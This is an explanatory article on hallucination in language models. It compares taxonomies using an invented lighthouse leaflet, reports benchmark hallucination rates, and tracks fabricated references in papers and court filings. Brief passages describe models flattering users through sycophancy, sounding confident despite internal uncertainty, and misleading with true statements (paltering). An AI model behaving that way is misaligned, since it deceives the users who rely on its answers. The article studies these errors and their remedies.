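# Hallucination and unreliable use of context in instruction-tuned language models, and grounding and attribution as remedies

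## What hallucination is, and the kinds of error it covers

A large language model is a program that writes by predicting what is likely to come next, one small piece of text at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests and answer as an assistant. Their prose is fluent whether or not it is true. They may give a wrong date, name a book that doesn't exist, or misreport a document the user has just pasted in. Researchers call all of these errors hallucinations. In the broad sense, a hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact although it is false or unsupported by anything the model has learned or been given.

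Developers most often respond to hallucination with grounding, which means giving the model documents to answer from, and attribution, which means having it cite those documents. Whether either helps depends on the kind of error, and researchers have classified the errors in several incompatible ways.

### Where an answer comes from

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) divides the training of an instruction-tuned model into three stages. In the first, pre-training, the model processes an enormous body of text, predicting each next token (a word or a fragment of one). When a prediction is wrong, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the right token more likely next time. No one enters facts by hand, but a model cannot reliably finish "The capital of France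 is" without having Paris stored in some form, and by the end of pre-training the weights hold a vast amount of such information. This is called the model's parametric knowledge, or more loosely its memory.

A pre-trained model only continues text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions, as if it were completing a worksheet. Developers therefore add supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on pairs of instructions and good responses. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare rival answers to the same request, a separate model learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the language model towards answers that the separate model scores highly. These later stages favour true answers only as far as the people who write and compare the answers notice whether they are true.

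The model's weights are fixed by the time a user asks a question. The model reads its context, which consists of the question, the developer's instructions, the earlier conversation, and any documents or search results. It then writes its answer token by token, drawing on both the context and its parametric knowledge. The finished text doesn't show which words came from which source. This is often harmless, because the two sources agree or only one of them covers the subject. Researchers call a disagreement between the context and the parametric knowledge a knowledge conflict.

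A model can also abstain, meaning it declines to answer or replies "I don't know". How well it chooses when to do so depends on its calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model is 80% confident in each of a hundred answers, about eighty of them are correct.

Grounding means basing a model's answer on documents or data in the context. A user can supply these directly, for example by pasting a contract into the chat. More often, software searches a collection or the web for relevant passages and adds them to the context before the model answers, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

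Attribution means linking each statement in an answer to a source that a reader can check for support. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed a test for this in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A source P supports a statement s if an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to P, s". In one of their examples, a passage gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release date of his album *Wonderwall Music* as November 1968. The passage supports the statement that Harrison was 25 when the album came out, although the reader has to do the subtraction. By design, the test doesn't measure truth, so a statement can pass and still be false if the source is wrong.

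### A leaflet and six wrong answers

An invented case makes the differences easier to see. A tourist office has a leaflet about a lighthouse, and a user puts its text in the context:

> Agnes Holm designed the lighthouse at Skerrow Point, which opened in 1874. In 1902 a storm wrecked the lamp room, and Peter Vance rebuilt it.

The lighthouse opened in 1847, but the leaflet misprints the year with two digits swapped. The rest of the leaflet is correct. An old travel website in the model's training text wrongly credits the design to a John Marsh. The user asks who designed the lighthouse and when it opened. Here are six bad answers, each cut to the relevant part.

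- "Peter Vance designed it." This contradicts the leaflet, where Vance only rebuilt the lamp room.
- "Agnes Holm, who trained in Edinburgh, designed it." The training is an addition. Neither the leaflet nor any other record has anything about it.
- "John Marsh designed it." The model has ignored the leaflet and reproduced the website's mistake from memory.
- "It opened in 1874." This is a faithful copy of the misprint.
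- "Agnes Holm designed it, according to Tait's *Lights of the Northern Coast*." There is no such book.
- "Agnes Holm designed it for a fee of £400, according to the leaflet." The leaflet exists, but there is no fee in it.

Anyone at the tourist office would call all six wrong, but which of them are hallucinations, and of what kind, depends on the definition.

### Checking the answer against the document

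The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination comes from research on automatic summaries. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had annotators mark up one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. A summary counted as hallucinated if it contained any stretch of words that the article did not support. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the article, while an extrinsic one adds material the article does not contain.

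One of the articles was about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One system's phrase "former London mayor Sadiq Khan" was an intrinsic error, because the article mentions both Khan and the mayoralty but does not describe him as a former mayor. The name "Nigel Goldsmith" was an extrinsic error, because "Nigel" does not appear in the article.

Two years later, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, applied the two terms to translation, dialogue and other tasks, with slightly different definitions. In their version, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one is a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts. People often cite the two versions together, but they give different results for the John Marsh answer. Maynez and colleagues would call it extrinsic because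 his name comes from outside the leaflet, as Nigel's came from outside the article. Ji and colleagues would call it intrinsic because it contradicts the leaflet. Under both versions, the Vance answer is intrinsic and the Edinburgh answer is extrinsic. The 1874 answer is not a hallucination, because it matches the document exactly.

These definitions leave open whether adding true information that is not in the source is a fault. In the Goldsmith example, one system dated the election to 2016. The year was correct but did not appear in the article, so Maynez and colleagues call it a factual hallucination. They reported no consensus among researchers on whether to tolerate such additions, but favoured allowing them when they improve the summary. This exception would cover few cases in their data, where more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were false.

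*HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark covering nine kinds of task, applies a strict rule when the model has a document to work from. Any fact that does not follow from the document counts against the model, true or not. The claim that Holm trained in Edinburgh would therefore count as an error even if it were correct. The right rule probably depends on the task. Ji and colleagues observe that people who build summarisers tolerate very little unsupported content, while those who build chatty dialogue systems accept more because they also want the conversation to be engaging.

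### Checking the answer against the world

People ask chatbots many questions without supplying a document, so there is no source text for the answer to be unfaithful to. Huang and colleagues therefore proposed a different top-level division. They separate factuality hallucinations, which fail a check against real-world facts, from faithfulness hallucinations, which are inconsistent with the context, including the user's instructions.

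Factuality hallucinations either contradict known facts, such as crediting Thomas Edison with the telephone, or fabricate them, such as claiming that the building of the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. In a faithfulness hallucination, the model may disregard an instruction, for instance by answering "What is the capital of France?" when the user wanted the question translated into Spanish. It may also misrepresent a supplied text or contradict its own reasoning.

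With this change, the 1874 answer counts as a hallucination. It is faithful to the leaflet but false, so it is a factuality error. The Vance and Marsh answers are both false and unfaithful to the leaflet, so they are errors of both kinds. Because tests of factuality and faithfulness can count the same sentence, their rates can't be added to get a total.

### Checking the answer against what the model had to go on

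*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), co-written by the 2022 survey's lead author, Ziwei Ji, objects to this scheme and proposes removing factual error from the concept of hallucination. It defines a hallucination as an output that is inconsistent with the training data or the input, and classes any other false output as a factual error. Bang, Ji and colleagues argue that deciding whether a statement is true requires an authority outside the model, and people can disagree about that authority. Whether a statement agrees with the training data and the input is, in their view, a question about the model alone.

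Bang and colleagues illustrate their definition with questions about the Olympics. In one example, a model whose training text ends in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 where the most recent Summer Games were held, and it answers Tokyo. The answer is out of date and therefore wrong, but it is not a hallucination because the training data support it. In another, a user supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where they were held according to the document. The model answers Paris, which is true but counts as a hallucination under this definition because it contradicts the document the user asked about. Bang and colleagues concede that when an input conflicts with a well-known fact, the developer has to decide whether faithfulness to the input or factual accuracy matters more for the application.

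They keep the old labels but change the meaning of one. Intrinsic still refers to the input. Extrinsic used to mean that the source document could neither confirm nor contradict a statement, but now means that the statement is inconsistent with the training data. A reader who meets "extrinsic hallucination" in a paper from 2025 or later has to check which meaning is intended. The new categories can also overlap, because their definition of intrinsic hallucination includes statements that the input merely fails to support. The Edinburgh answer, for example, fits both definitions. Others have still adopted the separation. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) bases its experiments on it and credits the argument to a 2024 paper by Augenstein and colleagues.

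Researchers disagree about the proposal when a model has learned a falsehood. Suppose the user asks about the lighthouse without supplying the leaflet, and the model answers "John Marsh" because the website was in its training text. Bang and colleagues would call this a factual error, not a hallucination. Ravichander and colleagues would call it a hallucination and sort it by origin. Their Type A covers cases where the training data contained the correct fact but the model still got it wrong. Type B covers cases where the training data contained the falsehood, or the model took something out of context. Type C covers cases where the training data contained neither the fact nor the falsehood. The Marsh answer is Type B, as are many of the non-existent software packages that models try to import when they write code. Ravichander and colleagues found the names of these packages word for word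 in training collections. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, also sort by origin, but they use the stage at which the fault arises, which can be the data, the training, or the moment of answering.

Any definition of hallucination that refers to training data is hard to apply in practice, because outsiders usually cannot see the data. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that every leading model was trained on it. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) accept Bang and colleagues' definition in principle but point out that an answer that disagrees with Wikipedia may agree with something else in the model's training data. They therefore require the model to cite a source for each factual claim, and then they look the source up.

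The last two lighthouse answers show two kinds of citation error. A reference failure is a citation to a source that does not exist or that the answer wrongly identifies, as with Tait's book. A content failure is a citation to a real source that does not support the statement, as with the £400 fee. Fan and colleagues give an example of a content failure in a claim that SimpleQA, a set of factual test questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The claim correctly cites the SimpleQA paper, but that paper requires answers that do not change over time. Content failures are harder to catch because the reader has to open the source and read it.

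Applied to the six answers, the three main taxonomies give these results.

| Answer | Ji and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Bang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vance designed it | Intrinsic | Factuality and faithfulness | Intrinsic |
| Holm trained in Edinburgh | Extrinsic | Factuality (fabrication) | Extrinsic, arguably intrinsic |
| Marsh designed it | Intrinsic | Factuality and faithfulness | Intrinsic; only a factual error if there is no leaflet |
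| It opened in 1874 | Not a hallucination | Factuality | Not a hallucination; a factual error |
| Tait's book (reference failure) | Extrinsic | Factuality (fabrication) | Extrinsic |
| £400, citing the leaflet (content failure) | Extrinsic | Factuality and faithfulness | Intrinsic |

### Why the taxonomies disagree

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that every definition depends on the same three choices, which usually go unstated: a reference world, which determines what is true; how much of that world the model can access; and a conflict policy, which determines which source takes precedence when two disagree. Given these choices, each claim in an answer is true, false or unknown, and the answer contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false.

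Whether an answer counts as a hallucination can depend on what it is checked against. In their opening example, a model reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street but, when asked where he lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries would mark that reply as a hallucination because it contradicts the text, while one who works on general knowledge questions would mark it correct.

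The 1874 answer is likewise true if the reference is the leaflet and false if it is the county's records. So whether a statement copied faithfully from a false document is a hallucination depends on the chosen reference. Either way, the error is in the leaflet. Training the model to read more carefully would only make it repeat the misprint more reliably. The remedy is to correct the leaflet or supply a better source alongside it.

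Under this scheme, the Edinburgh claim comes out as unknown because nobody can establish where Agnes Holm trained. Liu and colleagues do not count unknown claims as hallucinations, though Ravichander and colleagues would count this one. Invented details about obscure people are among the errors users most need warning about, and they are also the most likely to come out as unknown. A benchmark that strictly follows the unified definition could therefore report a reassuringly low hallucination rate because it does not count them. The definition does allow a benchmark designer to set a stricter policy that treats anything the document does not support as false.

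### Mistakes that may not be hallucinations

Suppose the software searches for a leaflet on Skerrow Point and returns one for Skerrow Head, a few miles down the coast. The model reads it correctly and so names the wrong designer. Fan and colleagues would call this a retrieval error and would not count it as a hallucination, because the model used the text it was given correctly. They also exclude reasoning errors, such as when a model copies 1874 and 1902 correctly from the leaflet but subtracts wrongly and answers that the first lamp room lasted 38 years.

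Some papers define hallucination more broadly. Huang and colleagues include logical inconsistency among the faithfulness hallucinations, and give the example of a model that reaches 2x = 8 and then concludes that x = 3. The broadest definition is in *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 693 recorded runs by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a web browser. Its fourteen subcategories include retrieval of false material, arithmetic errors, unnecessary tool calls, and even mistaken messages from the user. *AgentHallu* counts a run as hallucinated if it ends in a plausible answer that differs from the correct one. This definition suits the paper's aim of finding the step where a run went wrong, but a hallucination rate based on it does not measure how often a model makes things up.

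Lying is different again, because a liar believes one thing and asserts another in order to mislead, and none of the taxonomies above uses belief or intent as a criterion. There is some evidence of a similar distinction in models. Huang and colleagues cite research in which a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing text, carry a signal of whether a statement is true, and the output sometimes departs from that signal. Their main example is sycophancy, in which a model goes along with a user's opinion at the expense of the truth. Liu, Gangal and colleagues likewise set aside what they call incentive errors, where a model may register its own uncertainty but has learned to sound confident regardless. Yet their formal definition considers only the claims in the output, so a false claim that arises in this way would still meet it. Most benchmarks also check only the output,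 so published hallucination rates presumably include some of these errors, though the number is unknown.

Many tests mark the answer "I don't know" as incorrect, just as they would a confident falsehood. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) say they think this has confused the field. They reviewed 91 papers from five leading conferences with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of these papers' first authors. All but one agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four reported having done so in their own work.

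Kim and colleagues use "hallucination" only for confident errors, which they sort by asking the question again with different wording, different instructions or a different level of randomness in the output. If any of these changes produces the right answer, the model had the knowledge and misapplied it. They call this a semantic illusion, after the trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, to which people answer "two" even though they know it was Noah. A model has a semantic illusion if, without the leaflet, it answers "Marsh" to "Who designed the lighthouse?" and "Holm" to "Name the architect". If none of the changes produces the right answer, the error is a confabulation, and the model probably needs outside information.

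The labels stabilize after about ten paraphrases, so the test takes little enough computation to be practical. They still depend on which paraphrases were tried, since an eleventh might succeed where ten had failed. The rules also classify some cases oddly. If no version of the question gets a right answer, a single "I don't know" to any of them takes the case out of the hallucination category, even if the user who asked the original question got a confident, false answer.

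### The dispute over the word

In psychology, a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, so the term is a poor fit for a program that only processes text and perceives nothing. Language researchers took the term from computer vision, where, as Ji and colleagues recount, it first had a favourable sense and described software that added plausible detail to sharpen a blurred image. Many researchers want to replace it. Kim and colleagues report a study in which about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication". Others favour "confabulation", the clinical term for false stories that patients tell to fill gaps in memory, with no intent to deceive. This analogy is closer because it concerns memory instead of the senses. Kim and colleagues object that it fits only errors where the knowledge is missing, so they use it for only half of their scheme.

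In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater proposed the word "bullshit" instead of "hallucination". Their argument draws on Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes the relevant passage, which distinguishes a liar, who misrepresents the facts or his beliefs about them, from a bullshitter, who misrepresents what he is up to and may not care whether what he says is true. Hicks, Humphries and Slater think the second description fits a language model, which produces truthful-looking text with no concern for truth. One advantage of the label is that it does not imply that the model works differently when it is wrong. But it applies to "Agnes Holm designed it" as much as to the six bad answers, so it does not help to sort errors. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, replied that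 models can bullshit, in the sense of asserting things without first assessing whether they are true, but need not do so if they have suitable guardrails.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues consider the term "hallucination" too well established to replace, and usage so far supports this view. Indifference to truth has proved more useful as something to measure. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) introduces an index of it and also covers paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. Because the statements are true, checking an answer claim by claim against the leaflet or the world would not catch paltering.

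## How often current models make up facts and references

A model that answers without documents or a search tool can draw only on its parametric knowledge. Testers measure how often it makes things up by asking it factual questions and comparing its replies with the known answers. The rates depend heavily on how hard the questions are and how the test treats "I don't know".

### A test of memory

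The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of this kind and updates it as new models come out. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from taxation to Python libraries. One question is which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 Arkansas case (Faulkner County). Another is who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in epistemology (Carl Ginet). A program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were ambiguous or depended on trivia about the source itself. Jackson and colleagues also tested models from many leading developers on the questions and used the results to keep the set difficult.

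The model is instructed to give only the answer, and to admit when it doesn't know rather than give a wrong one. A second model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If a model says it doesn't know who proposed the fake barn thought experiment but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, the reply counts as not attempted. The grading is strict about detail, so some of the errors are closer to incomplete answers than to inventions. For example, when a question asks for a three-part version number and the answer is 1.5.0, a reply of "1.5" is marked incorrect.

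Artificial Analysis reports two main figures besides plain accuracy. With c correct answers, p partially correct, i incorrect and a abstentions, they are:

- net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score runs from −100 to 100. A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and everything else earns nothing. The hallucination rate is the share of questions the model answered wrongly, rather than abstaining, out of all those it did not answer correctly. A model with 90 right answers, 8 wrong ones and 2 abstentions has a hallucination rate of 80%, which is easy to misread as the share of all its answers that are wrong.

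This is a check against the world, so Bang and colleagues would class many of the errors as factual errors, not hallucinations.

### From 4.8 to 67 in a year

When the test came out in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero. The other 33 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8. A program that refused every question would have scored zero and placed fourth. The launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), partly attributed the poor results to earlier benchmarks, which gave models and their developers an incentive to attempt every question.

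In October 2026 Artificial Analysis moved to *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which drops questions that had become too easy. This lowered most models' scores. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on the new version, with 79% of the questions answered correctly and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model got about 12% wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of the 21% it didn't get right that it answered wrongly, is therefore roughly 57%. Both published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.

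The table lists this result with four from the launch. The "wrong" column, the column after it, and the net scores of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku were calculated in the same way.

| Model | Version | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Nov 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | Nov 2025 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% | just above 0 |
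| GPT-5 (high) | Nov 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Nov 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | about −6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 67 |

Fable 5.2 makes well under half as many errors as Claude 4.1 Opus did, on a harder set of questions, yet its hallucination rate is higher. This can happen because the rate is calculated only over the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. For example, a model that gets 40 questions right, gets 30 wrong and abstains on 30 has a hallucination rate of 50%. If training on more text teaches it the answers to 20 of the questions it abstained on, it then has 60 right, 30 wrong and 10 abstentions. Its rate rises to 75%, although it makes the same number of errors as before.

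About one in eight of Fable 5.2's attempted answers is wrong, which is the more useful number for someone reading them. The 57% matters more for deciding whether to believe it on a subject at the edge of its knowledge, because the model usually gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one.

### Knowing more and guessing less

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate on the current leaderboard, at 4%, but it is not the most knowledgeable model. Fable 5.2, at different settings, holds the top three places on net score, which subtracts errors from correct answers. The third-place score is 64, so Carbon scores no more than that. Since Carbon makes few errors, it must answer at most about two thirds of the questions correctly, and it nearly always abstains or gives a partial answer on the rest. LFM3-1.7B is close behind on hallucination rate, at 8%. With only 1.7 billion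 weights, it can store far fewer facts than Fable 5.2, but it seldom guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

Among models with downloadable weights, Jackson and colleagues found that larger ones answered more questions correctly, but size did not predict how often a model guessed when it didn't know the answer. At launch, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with a hallucination rate of 51%, had a better net score than larger versions of Kimi K2 because it guessed less. Training can change how often a model guesses without changing what it knows, and scoring that rewards guesses encourages more guessing.

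The better kind of model depends on how much harm an error does. The net score gives right and wrong answers equal weight, but other weightings are possible. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version might halve the penalty for wrong answers, while a heavier penalty seems more sensible in medicine or law. With a penalty of five points per error, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 60 = 19, and any model with Carbon's 4% rate would beat it by getting a third of the questions right.

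These percentages don't estimate how often a chatbot is wrong in ordinary use, because the questions are deliberately hard, all in English, and mostly from sources in English-speaking countries. GPT-5 wrote the questions, so their wording may also favour related models. Memorisation is less of a concern, because the firm publishes only a tenth of the set, and across 86 models the average score on the public questions was within 0.2 points of the average on the private ones.

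### References that don't exist

Made-up references are easier to track over time, because a cited book or article usually either exists or doesn't. In *Fabrication and Errors in the Bibliographic Citations Generated by ChatGPT* (2023), Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT write short literature reviews and then tried to find every work it cited. The GPT-3.5 version had made up 55% of its citations.

Other early tests gave very different figures. Chelli and Ruetsch-Chelli (2024), in *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, gave three models the selection criteria of eleven published medical reviews and asked for matching studies. They counted a reference as hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong. GPT-4 hallucinated 28.6% of its references, GPT-3.5 39.6%, and Google's Bard 91.4%. The problem did not fade steadily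 after that. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises a 2025 study in which GPT-4o produced 274,000 references from memory for 10,000 papers in many disciplines, and only 40–50% of the references existed.

It is hard to see a trend in such numbers. According to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), most of the studies cover a few models each, under conditions too different to compare. The paper adds that all of them explicitly ask for citations, so they can't show how often a model gives a fake one without being asked.

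Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, avoid the first difficulty by keeping the test fixed and changing the model. They took 50 widely cited findings about language models, including Walters and Wilder's, and repeated each on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line of the effect against the models' release dates and compared its value at the end of September 2026 with the effect in the original paper. They called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the effect remained. Of the 50 findings, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had grown stronger.

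Fabricated citations are among the expired findings. On Walters and Wilder's prompts, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a reference. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a commentary on the work, interprets the results as showing that the leading models' fabrication rates are at or close to zero. The verdict alone doesn't establish this. The finding could expire with the trend line still at 11% (a fifth of 55%), or about one fake reference in nine, and the rule allows individual models to be much worse than the trend. Queen and Zou say that some models still invent references.

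They rate two related problems as only "weakened". Models still hallucinate about niche subjects and, when writing code, still call for software packages that don't exist, though they do both less than they used to. References may have improved more because a model writing a literature review can choose what to cite and stick to famous works. GPT-4o already tended to do this in the study of 274,000 references, where about 90% of the real works it cited were among the most-cited tenth of their field. A model asked about an obscure subject doesn't have that choice. If this is right, part of the improvement in references may come from safer choices, and a specialist who needs the one relevant paper on a narrow topic would benefit less from it.

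### Fake references in published papers

Invented references were spreading through the scientific literature while the leading models were improving on this test. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from January 2020 to August 2025. The papers came from three preprint archives (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, a collection of peer-reviewed biomedical articles.

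Zhao and colleagues looked up each title in two large bibliographic databases, which matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed entries that were unlikely to be academic works and cleaned up badly parsed titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. They then searched Google Scholar for the rest. A title that still had no match might be genuine, for example an obscure work that no database lists, so they did not label individual references as fake. Instead, they used the unmatched share before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, which had been roughly flat, as a baseline and treated any later excess over it as hallucination.

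By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN, which holds mostly social science and law. Assuming the trend continued to December, the researchers estimate 146,932 invented references in the four collections for 2025 alone. They consider this conservative because they counted only titles that don't exist, which leaves out real titles listed with the wrong authors and real papers that don't support the sentence citing them.

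The evidence that language models are responsible for the invented references is circumstantial but fairly strong. Across arXiv's subfields, the share of invented references was higher where the wording of abstracts suggested more AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44), and the same pattern held across individual papers. The share of arXiv papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with half or more unmatched grew by only 0.1. This looks more like many authors each accepting a suggestion or two without looking it up than like the output of a few paper mills. These authors tended to be inexperienced. Last authors on such papers had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers.

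### Fake cases in court

Court cases are the other long record of made-up references. In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023, two lawyers had used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the judge and the other side questioned them, they submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

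Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, collects such cases from around the world in a database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It mostly lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, and leaves out mere accusations. The database held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 23 November it held 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

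The quarterly figures for 2026 are falling, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 for roughly the first half of the last quarter. Charlotin credits better models and tools, and thinks the total is small, all things considered. But some of the fall may disappear as late cases are added. The four figures add up to 1,390, leaving 944 cases from earlier years. Adding the first quarter's 462 to those gives 1,406, so the May total had room for only 49 cases from the second quarter. That quarter was already half over, and its count now stands at 435. Evidently many decisions reach the database weeks or months late, so the figures for the latest quarters will keep growing.

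A separate British count includes suspected cases. It rose from 76 at the start of September, in Lee's *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026), to 100 at the end of October, in Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

Neither tracker can give a rate, because nobody knows how many filings contain AI-written text. The totals also depend on how carefully judges and opposing parties check the filings.

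### Why both findings can be true

The two kinds of evidence cover different periods. Zhao and colleagues' data stop in August 2025, before GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5 existed, and the papers in them were written even earlier. Publication can take long enough to span several generations of models. Turner gives the example of an article about generative AI that tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, but which a journal received in December 2025 and published in April 2026. If researchers writing papers in the summer of 2025 used models of that age, they used ones that invented half or more of their references when working without search.

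Delay can't be the whole explanation, since the curve was still rising in August 2025 and models had been improving since 2023. The number of fake references in print also depends on how many references people take from models and how many of the fakes they catch, so it can rise with growing use even as the error rate falls.

The audit does show that the models people were using in mid-2025 invented references at a rate well above zero. In SSRN, 1.91% of references were invented. The models' own rate would be that low only if they had supplied every reference in those papers and authors had caught none of the fakes. More realistic assumptions give a much higher rate. If models supplied one reference in ten and authors caught half of the fakes, about 38% of the references the models supplied were invented. Those two inputs are guesses, but the result is in the same range as the early laboratory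 tests.

People may also be using weaker models than the ones that top the leaderboards, which is plausible but hard to check. Hicks's *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026) says that most of the court cases involve people representing themselves, who often can't get a lawyer. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that those who filed hallucinated material most often used chatbots. But most entries in the database don't identify the model, according to Social Science Space. The entries that identify it include the specialised research tools of Westlaw and LexisNexis as well as ChatGPT.

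The evidence is mixed on whether invented references come from people using chatbots with search turned off. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* concludes that retrieval reduces fabrication, but it also reports invented references from models with web access. The timing also counts against this explanation. Invented references rose most steeply from the middle of 2024, about eighteen months after ChatGPT's release, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the arrival of AI search and research assistants, which made it easy to generate citations in bulk. The tasks differ too. Queen and Zou repeated a request for short literature reviews, whereas real papers are often about narrow subjects, where their results show less improvement.

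Better models will not remove invented references already in print. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references in arXiv submissions get past its moderators. They also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their journal versions, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Google Scholar lists some invented references as separate works because other papers cite them. An author who copies a reference from an earlier paper and checks it on Google Scholar may therefore find an entry for an article that does not exist.

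## Why learning to predict text produces false statements

Some of these errors come from mistakes in the training text, but a model would make others even if everything in that text were true. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, gave a statistical argument for this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended it to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They published a revised version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). The argument is about base models, which have had only pre-training.

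### Predicting and asserting

Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence about what a named woman ate for lunch, where, on which day and why. People often write sentences like this, so a good predictor of text gives them a fair amount of probability. It should also give high probability to "sandwich" or "salad" after "had a tuna". But if developers use the same model to write, it will produce such sentences about people and lunches it has no information on, and nearly all of them will be false.

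If the training text never gives a person's birthday, the best prediction after "was born on" is to spread the probability evenly over all 365 dates. To write the sentence, the model has to pick one date, and the result reads just like a statement of a known fact, so the uncertainty shows only when someone repeats the question. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

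### Writing compared with judging

Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing two tasks: writing a statement, and judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do the second task, because a user can look up the probability it gives to a statement and accept the statement if that is high enough. If a model is bad at judging in this way, it must also write a certain number of errors. The theorem uses these quantities:

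- V is the set of valid texts, which includes "I don't know", and E is the set of plausible but false ones. |V| and |E| are the number of texts in each.
- p is the distribution of the training text. The theorem assumes that it contains no errors.
- p̂ is the model's own distribution, and err is the probability that a text it writes is in E.
- err_iiv is the error rate on the "is it valid?" test. Half of the test statements come from p, and half are random picks from E. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|.
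- δ is the difference between two totals: the probability that the model gives to all the statements the classifier accepts, and the share of the training text that they make up.

The result is:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The proof treats the classifier's two possible mistakes separately. Suppose the classifier accepts a false statement. That statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, since otherwise the classifier would have rejected it. So accepted false statements are at least twice as common in the model's output as in the test.

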